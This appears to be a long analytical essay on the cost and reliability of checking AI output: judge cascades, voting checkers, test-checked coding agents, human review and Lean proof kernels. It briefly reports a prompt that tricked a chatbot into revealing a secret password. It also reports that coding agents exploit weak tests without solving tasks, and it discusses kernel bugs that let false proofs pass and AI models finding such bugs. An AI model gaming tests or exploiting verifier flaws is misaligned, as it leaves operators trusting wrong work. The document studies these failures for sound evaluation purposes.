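Escalation helps only if the next model gets the question right. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) finds that the confidence scores used in cascades often escalate questions that the later models also get wrong. The operator then pays for the extra model calls and still gets a wrong answer. A useful score would identify questions that the cheap model gets wrong and the expensive one gets right, which is harder than recognising a difficult question.

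Some operators score answers with a very fast model and send only those with middling scores to a language-model judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites one such system that cut costs by 70% to 80% and lost less than 2% in accuracy. It also reports that, in rubric grading, language models repeated 96% of a fast model's confident mistakes. It advises measuring how strongly the two models' errors are correlated before building such a cascade.

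*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cascades of judges could match the best language-model judge for less than half its cost on seven sets of answers. They did much less to improve accuracy. On one set, the cascade was 3.7 points better than the best single judge in its group but 1.4 points worse than the best judge overall. A cascade therefore mainly lowers the price of getting the expensive judge's verdicts, including its mistakes.

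### Retraining on the judge's verdicts

Each escalation also produces a better answer to a question the student got wrong, and training the student on these answers might reduce how often it needs to escalate. Rajput and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter student on grade-school problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In each round, the student answered new questions, a stronger model (the teacher) answered the ones the judge rejected, and the researchers retrained the student on the teacher's answers.

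The student got worse, but the judge's estimates did not show it. The true error rate of the answers delivered to users ranged from 14% to 32% over the rounds, while the judge's estimate stayed near 3%. Three different teachers, one from the student's own model family, gave no better result, and with continued training the student eventually lost the ability to produce answers in the right format.

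Each training run used a single random seed, so another run could turn out differently. The retrained students were small (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and the training recipe was simple, so the experiment doesn't show that retraining on rejected answers always fails. The gap between the judge's estimate and the truth is better established. An untrained copy of the student had a true error rate of about 13%, more than four times what the judge reported.

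Successful retraining would not have closed the gap either, because the student is corrected only for errors that the judge catches. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues where retraining did improve the student, the true error rate fell from 33% to 25%, while the judge's estimate stayed near 5%. Using four judges with independent blind spots lowered the true rate to 14%, while randomly auditing 40% of the answers lowered it only to 22%. But the simulation made the blind spots independent by design, and those of real judges may not be.

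### Voting and the one-in-a-trillion claim

If independent checkers were cheap, errors would become extremely rare. Watts and Sokol (2024) estimated in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* that a system of voting checkers could reach a failure rate of one in a trillion at 41 times the cost of an unchecked answer.

Their test case was a customer-service chatbot with a secret password. They found a prompt that often tricked it into revealing the password, then had several copies of GPT-3.5 vote on each response. If enough of them disapproved, the chatbot tried again. To estimate the error rates, they generated 50 responses, of which 11 revealed the password, and checked each one 50 times. A single check approved 18.4% of the bad responses and 95.3% of the good ones, and cost 1.41 times as much as generating a response.

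If checks err independently, their error probabilities multiply, so a bad response gets past all sixteen with probability 0.184<sup>16</sup>, or about 1.7 in a trillion. Requiring all sixteen to approve would reject more than half of the good responses and cost about 65 times as much as an unchecked answer. Allowing a few disapprovals and adjusting the number of checkers accordingly lowers the cost to 41 times that of an unchecked answer.

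Watts and Sokol recognised that some bad responses are more convincing than others, so their second estimate gives each of the 50 responses its own approval rate. This raises the cost of a one-in-a-trillion failure rate to about 160 times. But eleven bad responses are too small a sample to reveal much about rare ones. If one bad response in 1,000 were convincing enough to get past every checker, the failure rate could never fall below about one in 3,500, however many checkers voted. By the formula for audits that find nothing, eleven examples can't rule out that 24% of bad responses are this convincing.

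They also ran the system with six checkers, rejecting a response if at least four disapproved. Of 1,000 accepted responses, 32 were bad. They took this 3.2% failure rate as support for their estimates because it lay between their two predictions, 2.2% and 4.2%. But the chatbot produced 168 bad responses in all, including those rejected, so the panel let through 19% of them, about the same as a single checker. Independent checkers would have let through 8%. The overall failure rate looked better than this because the chatbot gave the password away less often than in the first sample. A test with a 3.2% failure rate also can't confirm an extrapolation to one in a trillion.

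Using different models as checkers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 examples, and their most common answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

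effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1) × correlation]

For k = 9 this gives the equivalent of 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% predicted under independence. Models from different companies were nearly as correlated as models from the same company, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

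Many of Kohli's examples were chosen because people disagree on them, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. But that can't explain all of them, because the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on the examples where at least 80% of people agreed, and to about 2.0 on a separate test of choosing the better of two answers. The models are no longer current, and newer ones could share more or fewer errors.

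A correlation of this size makes the one-in-a-trillion estimate far too low. Suppose each checker still approves 18.4% of bad responses, but their verdicts on those responses have a correlation of 0.39, with approval rates following the beta distribution used earlier for task difficulty. A bad response then has about a 0.8% chance of getting past all sixteen checkers, several billion times higher than if the checkers were independent. Doubling the number of checkers to 32 reduces the chance only to about 0.3%.

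### The case for combining weak verifiers

Combining judges can still help when they differ a lot in quality. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a method for weighting many imperfect verifiers without a large set of labelled answers. In the paper's tests, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks, and Weaver picked one of the 100 using 33 open models as verifiers.

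| Way of choosing the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver converts each verifier's scores into yes-or-no votes and discards verifiers that seem uninformative. It then estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. If two verifiers err independently, their rate of agreement depends only on their accuracies and the share of answers that are correct. Weaver estimates that share from a labelled sample of about 1%. Comparing many pairs gives enough equations to estimate every verifier's accuracy, and Weaver then gives more weight to the more accurate ones.

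This method again assumes independent errors, so the size of the gain is surprising. Kohli tried a similar weighting method along with two others, and the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The results probably differ because Kohli's models were about equally accurate, with error rates between 28% and 36%, so weighting them could gain little. The success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points, so a simple average gave the bad ones too much influence. Weaver's task is also easier, since it only has to rank a correct answer above the wrong ones. Shared errors still limit it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute to biases the verifiers share on hard examples.

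Weaver always returns an answer, and 12.3% of its answers are wrong. This is a large improvement over using the first answer, but an operator who loses a lot from each error would also need a rule for rejecting even the best of the 100 answers. The accuracy figures don't show how well Weaver's scores would support such a rule.

Checking also takes a lot of compute. Generating and checking 100 answers to one question took about 35 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations), and generation seems to account for only about 1 of them. To reduce this, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single verifier with 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the total to 1.01 exaFLOPs, a saving of 97%. The 99.97% saving they headline appears to cover only the checking. They trained the small verifier on 80% of the data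 for a task and tested it on the other 20%, so an operator with a new kind of task will probably have to run all the large verifiers first. That expense belongs in S, the cost of building the verifier.

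## Code checked by tests and reviewers

Software suits generate-then-check because a computer can run a proposed program and compare its behaviour with the expected behaviour. The generator is usually a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. Given a bug description, the agent produces a patch, a set of changes to the existing code. Automated tests then check the patch for a few cents. If the patch passes, the agent submits it as a pull request, a proposal that other programmers can inspect, and a reviewer decides whether to merge it into the project. If no patch gets through, a programmer writes the fix.

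A test run costs cents and a review costs tens of dollars, so the economics depend on how much of the reviewer's work the tests can do.

### What a passing test establishes

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. If a test fails before a patch and passes afterwards, the patch has changed the reported behaviour. Regression tests should pass both before and after, which shows that the patch has not changed the other behaviour they check. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests. Correctness is a much broader claim, that the program does what it should on every input it has to handle.

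*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Seaborn, a charting library whose users wanted its curve-fitting function to handle missing data. One agent's patch removed the gaps from the x and y values separately, then reported an error if the two lists had different lengths. The patch passed the project's test, which used data with gaps in both x and y, but it failed on data with a gap only in x.

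Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. But a test can run a faulty line without checking the result, so high coverage doesn't mean the tests would catch an error. Language models can write more tests cheaply, but someone then has to check them. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that writes tests and filters them automatically. In one evaluation, 75% of the tests it generated compiled, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests the tool recommended after filtering.

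### Wrong patches that pass

The best evidence on false accepts comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with a programmer's fix and the project's tests.

Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional tests, then ran them on the programmer's fix and on the agents' patches. Where the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been inadequate. In SWE-bench Verified and a related set of 300 issues, they found 345 wrong patches that had passed. Besides weak tests, another cause was the program that read the test logs, which sometimes recorded other text as the name of a test. Repairing it exposed 143 wrong patches, some of which the new tests also caught.

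Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched harder. Their method has three main steps:

1. GPT-5 writes tests for the code that the programmer's fix affects, including lines that no existing test runs.
2. It writes faulty versions of the fix that still pass the original tests.
3. It writes further tests that reject any faulty versions the new tests still accept.

Strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

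These figures also give a rough value for α. Thirty agents attempting 500 issues each make 15,000 attempts, of which 74% were accepted and 3,959 failed. If all the failures were wrong, the original tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, an α of about 36%. Some of the failures were probably correct, which would make α higher.

The older *UTBoost* tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. An operator who used those tests to judge correctness would have estimated that 1% of the patches were wrong, instead of 20%.

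Strengthened tests can also be wrong. In 53 of the 500 tasks, some of the new tests required incidental details of the programmer's fix, and the researchers had to correct those tests. Excluding those tasks still leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15%. Of 100 rejected patches the researchers examined by hand, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others, so most of the errors were more serious than formatting mistakes.

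This method is useful for auditing a verifier on past work, and it cost $4.98 for each task whose tests it improved. It can't check new fixes as they arrive, because it needs the programmer's finished fix as a reference. An operator who already has that fix has no use for the agent's patch.

Agents can also exploit weak tests without solving the problem. Bhati cites SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks, where researchers saw such behaviour in 13.8% of runs. No configuration in that study solved more than 30% of the tasks on its first attempt.

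### Correct patches that fail

Tests can be too strict as well as too weak. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 issues that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each issue. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description of 82 issues, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark.

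In 35.5% of the audited issues, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a valid patch that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered only a missing root in a number-theory function, but the tests also covered two other problems.

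If tests reject a correct patch for lacking an arbitrary function name, later patches will probably fail for the same reason. The operator then pays for every attempt allowed and for the programmer. Stating the required names in the task is much cheaper.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most over weak tests. These were the engineers' most common complaint about 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

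The best models now pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so they must be passing some of the broken tasks. They may be benefiting from weak tests, guessing unstated requirements or remembering the published solutions. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested on SWE-bench Verified could reproduce some original fixes or details of the problem text from memory. An agent can't remember a company's private code in this way, so a public score is a poor estimate of q. A pilot run on the company's own past issues would give a better estimate, provided the model never saw the fixes.

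### What maintainers would merge

Even perfect tests of behaviour leave out much of what a project's programmers want from a patch. In a March 2026 study, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. Maintainers are the programmers who decide what goes into a project. METR didn't tell the four reviewers whether a patch came from a person or a model.

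The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the merge rates for AI patches by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. The merge rate was 35 percentage points below the automated test score before this adjustment and still 24 points below it afterwards. The unadjusted figures imply that the maintainers would have merged about 37% of the AI patches that passed the tests.

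The maintainers rejected some of the other 63% because they failed to solve the problem or damaged other code, and others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Whether a badly written patch counts as an escaped error depends on the specification. Style hardly matters for a script that will run once, but in a project that people will maintain for ten years, bad style adds to the cost of every later change.

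If the 47 original fixes were good enough to merge, the 68% baseline means these reviewers had a false-reject rate of 32%. That probably overstates how much work they would have thrown away, because on average they considered the human fixes 90% of the way to being mergeable and in practice would have asked for changes.

The agents in this study used five models that are now old, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released by September 2025. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch. The maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks either, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. But METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The 24-point difference is therefore good evidence that benchmark scores overstate how much work is ready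 to merge, but it isn't an estimate for current agents.

A newer benchmark tries to measure directly whether patches are ready to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that open-source maintainers wrote for Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a patch scores zero if it fails an essential requirement and otherwise earns credit based on its quality, so these scores are lower than the share of acceptable patches. At least 51.8% of the patches across all the tasks must have met every essential requirement.

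These requirements can be demanding. One task was to write a function that prints warnings, and Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but the patch failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Writing such detailed requirements took the maintainers more than 40 hours per task. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is over $4,000, more than a company would spend to check one routine fix.

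### What review costs now

Coding agents have increased the amount of code that needs reviewing. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, and lines of code per human-submitted change rose 106%. Together, these increases imply about three times as much code per developer. The paper attributes over 80% of the growth to coding agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

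Other companies report the same pressure. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the main bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in that answer. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026), which surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company, also found that AI-written code added to reviewers' work. Developers who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up.

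Code review takes the author's time as well as the reviewer's. Bhati reports that at Google, a programmer spends about 60 minutes on an average change between requesting a review and submitting the final version. An agent that can answer the reviewer's comments itself saves the company most of that hour. Otherwise, a programmer still has to revise the change after the agent writes the first version.

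This may be why large increases in coding have led to much smaller increases in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. By the time developers were using autonomous agents, AI tools had raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%.

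#### Acceptance rates of AI pull requests

The share of agents' pull requests that projects accept is easy to measure but hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports a rate of 68.2% in the best quarter it covers. Studies summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, and large ones less often than small ones. But many of the rejected requests were duplicates or had received no attention, so a rejection doesn't show that the code was wrong.

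Acceptance also doesn't show that anyone checked the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' patches for performance problems. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of these patches, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. The projects with the highest merge rates accepted 96% of the patches from OpenAI's Codex, and 97% of those accepted patches received no third-party review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests on public GitHub projects were less likely than people's to be reviewed, although the difference was shrinking. Acceptance rates from such projects are weak evidence about q, because they depend on both the quality of the code and the project's willingness to merge it unread.

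#### Reviewing only the risky changes

Meta responded by letting software approve the safest changes. Its system scores each change for risk, uses a language model to look for specific dangers, runs automated checks and sends anything doubtful to a person. The system is a cheap verifier placed before a more expensive human one, and it cannot reject a change outright. By the time of the paper, it had reviewed 535,000 changes and merged 331,000 of them.

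The changes that Meta's system reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers later reversed them a third as often. Much of that difference must come from selection, since the system handles only changes that already looked safe. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The average flagged change is then 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before anyone reviews either. The low incident rate shows that the approved changes were safe on the whole. To find out whether human review would have made them safer, Meta would have to send a random sample of equally low-risk changes to human reviewers.

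#### Trials of developer speed

Trials of developer speed should in principle settle how much time agents save, because they include time spent checking and correcting code as well as writing it. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer).

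METR (2026) later reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for ten developers from the original trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore left out much of the work where AI helps most. Survey estimates, by contrast, are probably too high. When METR (2026) surveyed people about how much faster AI made them, the median answer was three times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier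 gap between believed and measured speed, gave lower estimates of the value AI added to their work than any other group.

Trial results can also differ when the developers are less experienced or the tasks are different. Bhati cites three randomised experiments covering 4,867 developers, in which AI assistance raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. A company deciding whether to use agents can't assume that any of these numbers will apply to it. It would learn more by timing its own programmers on similar fixes, with and without an agent, and counting the hours spent on review.

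### Comparing a program with its original

Some programming tasks need far less human judgement because a correct program already exists. A company may want to port a program to another language or make it faster without changing what it does. The original program is then the specification. The verifier runs both versions on the same input and rejects the new one if the outputs differ.

Comparing a new program's outputs with the original's avoids the main expense of ordinary testing, which is having someone decide the right answer for every test. The operator can compare millions of inputs for little more than the cost of computing. If a million randomly chosen inputs produce no differences, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the new program differs from the original on fewer than three inputs in a million. At a millisecond per comparison, this takes about 17 minutes of computing.

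The result applies only to inputs like those in the sample. A port of a payroll program could match the original on a million ordinary payslips and fail on 29 February. Three errors in a million can also be too many, since a service handling ten million requests a day could give 30 wrong answers daily. Full assurance would require a formal proof that the programs are equivalent. It is cheaper to add unusual inputs to the sample and run both versions side by side before switching over.

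A comparison can also reject good work. Two programs may list the same search results in a different order when either order is acceptable. Wu, Feng and colleagues make this point about alternative patches in general. The comparison also counts the original's bugs as correct behavior, so a port that fixes one will fail. In some cases that is the right outcome, because other software may depend on the bug.

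#### Faster kernels and AlphaEvolve

Google's AlphaEvolve depends on an automatic scorer. Speeding up a GPU kernel suits this method well because the scorer can compare the new kernel's output with the old one's and time both. If the new kernel is wrong or slower, the old one can stay in use.

Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so a verifier for kernels has to allow small rounding differences. If the tolerance is too tight, it rejects valid kernels, and if it is too loose, it accepts ones that gain speed by calculating less accurately. A search could also find a kernel that works only for the test inputs. As with Freivalds' test, the operator can guard against this by drawing new random inputs after the generator has committed to its answer. For a kernel that multiplies matrices, the operator can also run Freivalds' test on the results in production.

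The scorer should measure a kernel's speed as carefully as it checks the outputs. A kernel can be faster on the test machine but slower on the customer's, so the scorer should time it on the customer's hardware with the input sizes the customer uses.

#### Decompilation

Decompilation means reconstructing a program's source code from its compiled form. One version of the task has an almost ideal verifier. The operator compiles the proposed source with the original compiler and settings, then compares the result with the original program byte by byte. If every byte matches, the new source produces the same program, so the operator doesn't need to test it on sample inputs.

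The false-accept rate for that specification is zero, but the false-reject rate can be very high, because the comparison accepts only an exact match and two pieces of source code that do the same thing may compile to different bytes. This is tolerable because compiling a single function takes almost no compute, so an agent can make many attempts and see where the bytes differ. But a match doesn't make the code readable. Compiling usually removes names and comments, and the comparison doesn't check whether the agent's replacements make sense.

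### The cost of a fix and the cost of a port

We now apply the cost model to a routine bug fix. The only measured price per attempt here comes from Kryukov and Petrov (2026), who tested agents on tasks in Ruby on Rails, a web framework. Claude Fable 5.1's 63 runs cost $75 in total, and 58 of them succeeded. The acceptance rate and error share come from *SWE-ABS*, which tested older agents.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
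|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $1.19 | Kryukov and Petrov |
| One run of the tests | $0.05 | assumed |
| Patches that pass the tests | 74% | *SWE-ABS* |
| Passing patches that are wrong | 20% | *SWE-ABS* |
| One review | $50 | assumed: half an hour at $100 an hour |
| Wrong patches the reviewer accepts | 30% | assumed |
| Correct patches the reviewer accepts | 90% | assumed |
| Fallback: a programmer's fix | $250 | assumed: one hour to write it and a $50 review, plus Google's one hour of author time at $100 |
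| Loss from a wrong fix | $2,000 | assumed |

The reviewer sees only patches that pass the tests. The break-even rule then gives:

| Method of checking | Expected saving per attempt | Expected cost per attempt | Pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | $184 | $292 | no |
| Tests, then a reviewer | $144 | $125 | yes |
| Tests, then a reviewer, with a programmer answering the comments | $144 | $199 | no |

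With tests alone, almost all of the cost is the expected loss from wrong patches. Adding a reviewer costs $37 per attempt and prevents $204 of expected losses, but the reviewer also rejects some correct patches. The saving disappears if a programmer has to spend an hour answering comments on each patch that reaches review.

The best method depends on the loss from a wrong fix. Below about $760, the operator should skip the review. Between $760 and $2,420, the review is worth paying for, provided the agent answers the comments. Above $2,420, the programmer should write the fix. These thresholds assume that programmers never make mistakes. If one in 50 of their fixes were wrong, the true cost of the fallback would rise by $40, and the reviewed loop would save another $23 per attempt.

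Even a free agent would save only $1.19 more per attempt, whereas halving the share of passing patches that are wrong would raise the net saving from $18 to about $73.

All the figures in this example are assumptions. A programmer would need three days, at a cost of $2,400, to port a small program to a new language. An agent's attempt costs $20 and is right 30% of the time. Comparing the agent's version with the original costs $2 and misses one in 1,000 wrong ports. A wrong port that passes this check costs $5,000.

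Each attempt then saves an expected $722 and costs $25.50, including $3.50 for escaped errors. Building the comparison might cost another $1,000, which the first accepted port would more than recover. The loop would break even with an agent that was right about 1% of the time. The company could also pay a programmer $400 to check that each port that passed can be maintained, and still save a net $576 per attempt.

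The least certain of these assumptions is that the comparison misses only one wrong port in 1,000. At that rate, the loop pays as long as an escaped error costs less than about $1 million. If the comparison misses one wrong port in ten, perhaps because the recorded inputs leave out rare cases, the limit falls to about $12,000.

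## Proofs checked by a proof assistant

A formal proof can show that a new program matches the original on every input, whereas testing them on a million inputs leaves the rest unchecked. A computer can check the proof without running either program. Mathematicians also use this technique for theorems, and language models now write formal proofs too long for any person to read.

### How a kernel checks a proof

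Proof assistants check formal proofs step by step. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can build on. A proof goes through four steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean's language, using definitions from Mathlib or new ones.
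2. The generator writes a proof, usually as a series of short commands.
3. Lean's front end expands the commands into a proof object, which spells out every inference.
4. The kernel, a small program, goes through the proof object. Each inference has to follow from a basic rule of logic, an axiom or a theorem that the kernel has already accepted, and the last one has to give exactly the statement from step 1.

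One simple theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals 2m for some whole number m, so the two numbers can be written as 2m and 2n. The proof has to supply a whole number whose double is 2m + 2n. It supplies m + n and cites the distributive law, and the kernel confirms that the law gives 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). If the proof had supplied m + n + 1, the kernel would have rejected it because no rule gives 2m + 2n = 2(m + n + 1).

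Bugs in the front end don't endanger the result, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof object the front end produces. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a professor, a language model or a random search.

Proof assistants come closer to α = 0 than any other verifier in real use, so the break-even rule reduces to aF > g + v. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. At an assumed $100,000 per work-year, F would be $2 million. If an attempt and its check together cost $1,000, trying would pay as long as more than one attempt in 2,000 succeeded.

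Soundness also makes very long jobs possible. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. If a verifier let through one error per 10,000 accepted theorems, a proof of that length would contain at least one error 95% of the time.

### What machine-written proofs cost

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems with proofs written in Lean. It took up to three days per problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six. The Lean project's timeline shows quick progress after that, with AxiomProver solving 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition for undergraduates during the competition.

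In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open question about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Its system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

Fermat's Last Theorem was a different kind of task, because Andrew Wiles had already found a proof in the 1990s and it only had to be translated into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude did this in 11 days, largely on its own, and wrote 13 million lines. Mathematicians had been working on the same translation since 2024. Assuming 15 tokens per line and $25 per million tokens, writing out the final text would cost about $5,000. Even if planning and failed attempts cost a hundred times as much, the total would be about a quarter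 of the $2 million assumed for Kepler.

Line count is a poor measure of the work, because machine-written proofs contain a lot of padding. The company Math Inc. produced about 500,000 lines for a theorem on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and later pruning cut them to about 200,000.

Some mathematicians now hold back a result until the proof assistant's kernel has accepted it. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that Tristan Buckmaster published three results on fluid equations with Lean-verified proofs but withheld a fourth because its check had not finished.

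### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) uses a conversion that makes this about 250,000 pages of ordinary mathematics or more, which would take a century to read at ten pages every working day.

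One mathematician at MIT, using Claude Code, checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by machine in about a day (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). All the files compiled, and the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written kernels then accepted the whole proof. One of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and the other, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. At an assumed $0.05 per thread-hour, those two checks cost about $1.85 and $0.17. Compiling the files took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, by Jay's account.

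The checkers produced a few false rejections. Five files exceeded the default step limit of a third checker, lean4lean, and passed when Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche declined the proof because it didn't support one of the type definitions. Fixing problems like these takes a change of settings or a newer version, which costs far less than another attempt at the proof.

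Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks on separate servers and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all had finished without errors by 21 November. That day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof. If fifty people had each spent eight hours on this at $100 an hour, the labour would have cost $40,000, far more than the computing but very little for a result of this importance.

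Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Others had tried to shorten the original by deleting unused code, but Jay reports that this could remove at most about 8%, so the new version had to be a rewrite. It compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine that already has Mathlib. Rubinstein then ran it through six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it. Since the new version proves the same statements, nobody had to check that it preserved the original argument.

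### When the kernel has a bug

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof that Lean accepted.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the mistake to a missing check. While processing certain nested definitions, the kernel dropped some arguments without checking that they made sense. A proof could use such an argument to derive a contradiction. Any statement at all follows from a contradiction, so anyone who knew the trick could have "proved" anything. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug.

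Nanoda also accepted the false proof. That kernel did check the dropped arguments, but it had an unrelated bug, which the proof also exploited. Nanoda's bug had been fixed about a week before Lean's was reported, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worth the expense. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted, and compares them to a spare car towed behind the first that also fails to start. De Moura's account, published two days later, partly answers this. An OpenAI cybersecurity system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. It would therefore have stopped anyone who used those bugs to pass off a false theorem, though nobody had tried.

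Lean's record before 2026 was much better. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3. But that record comes from human use, and a false-accept rate depends on the generator as well as the verifier. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) attributes the recent cluster of bugs to AI models that are very good at finding them. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, though that could change.

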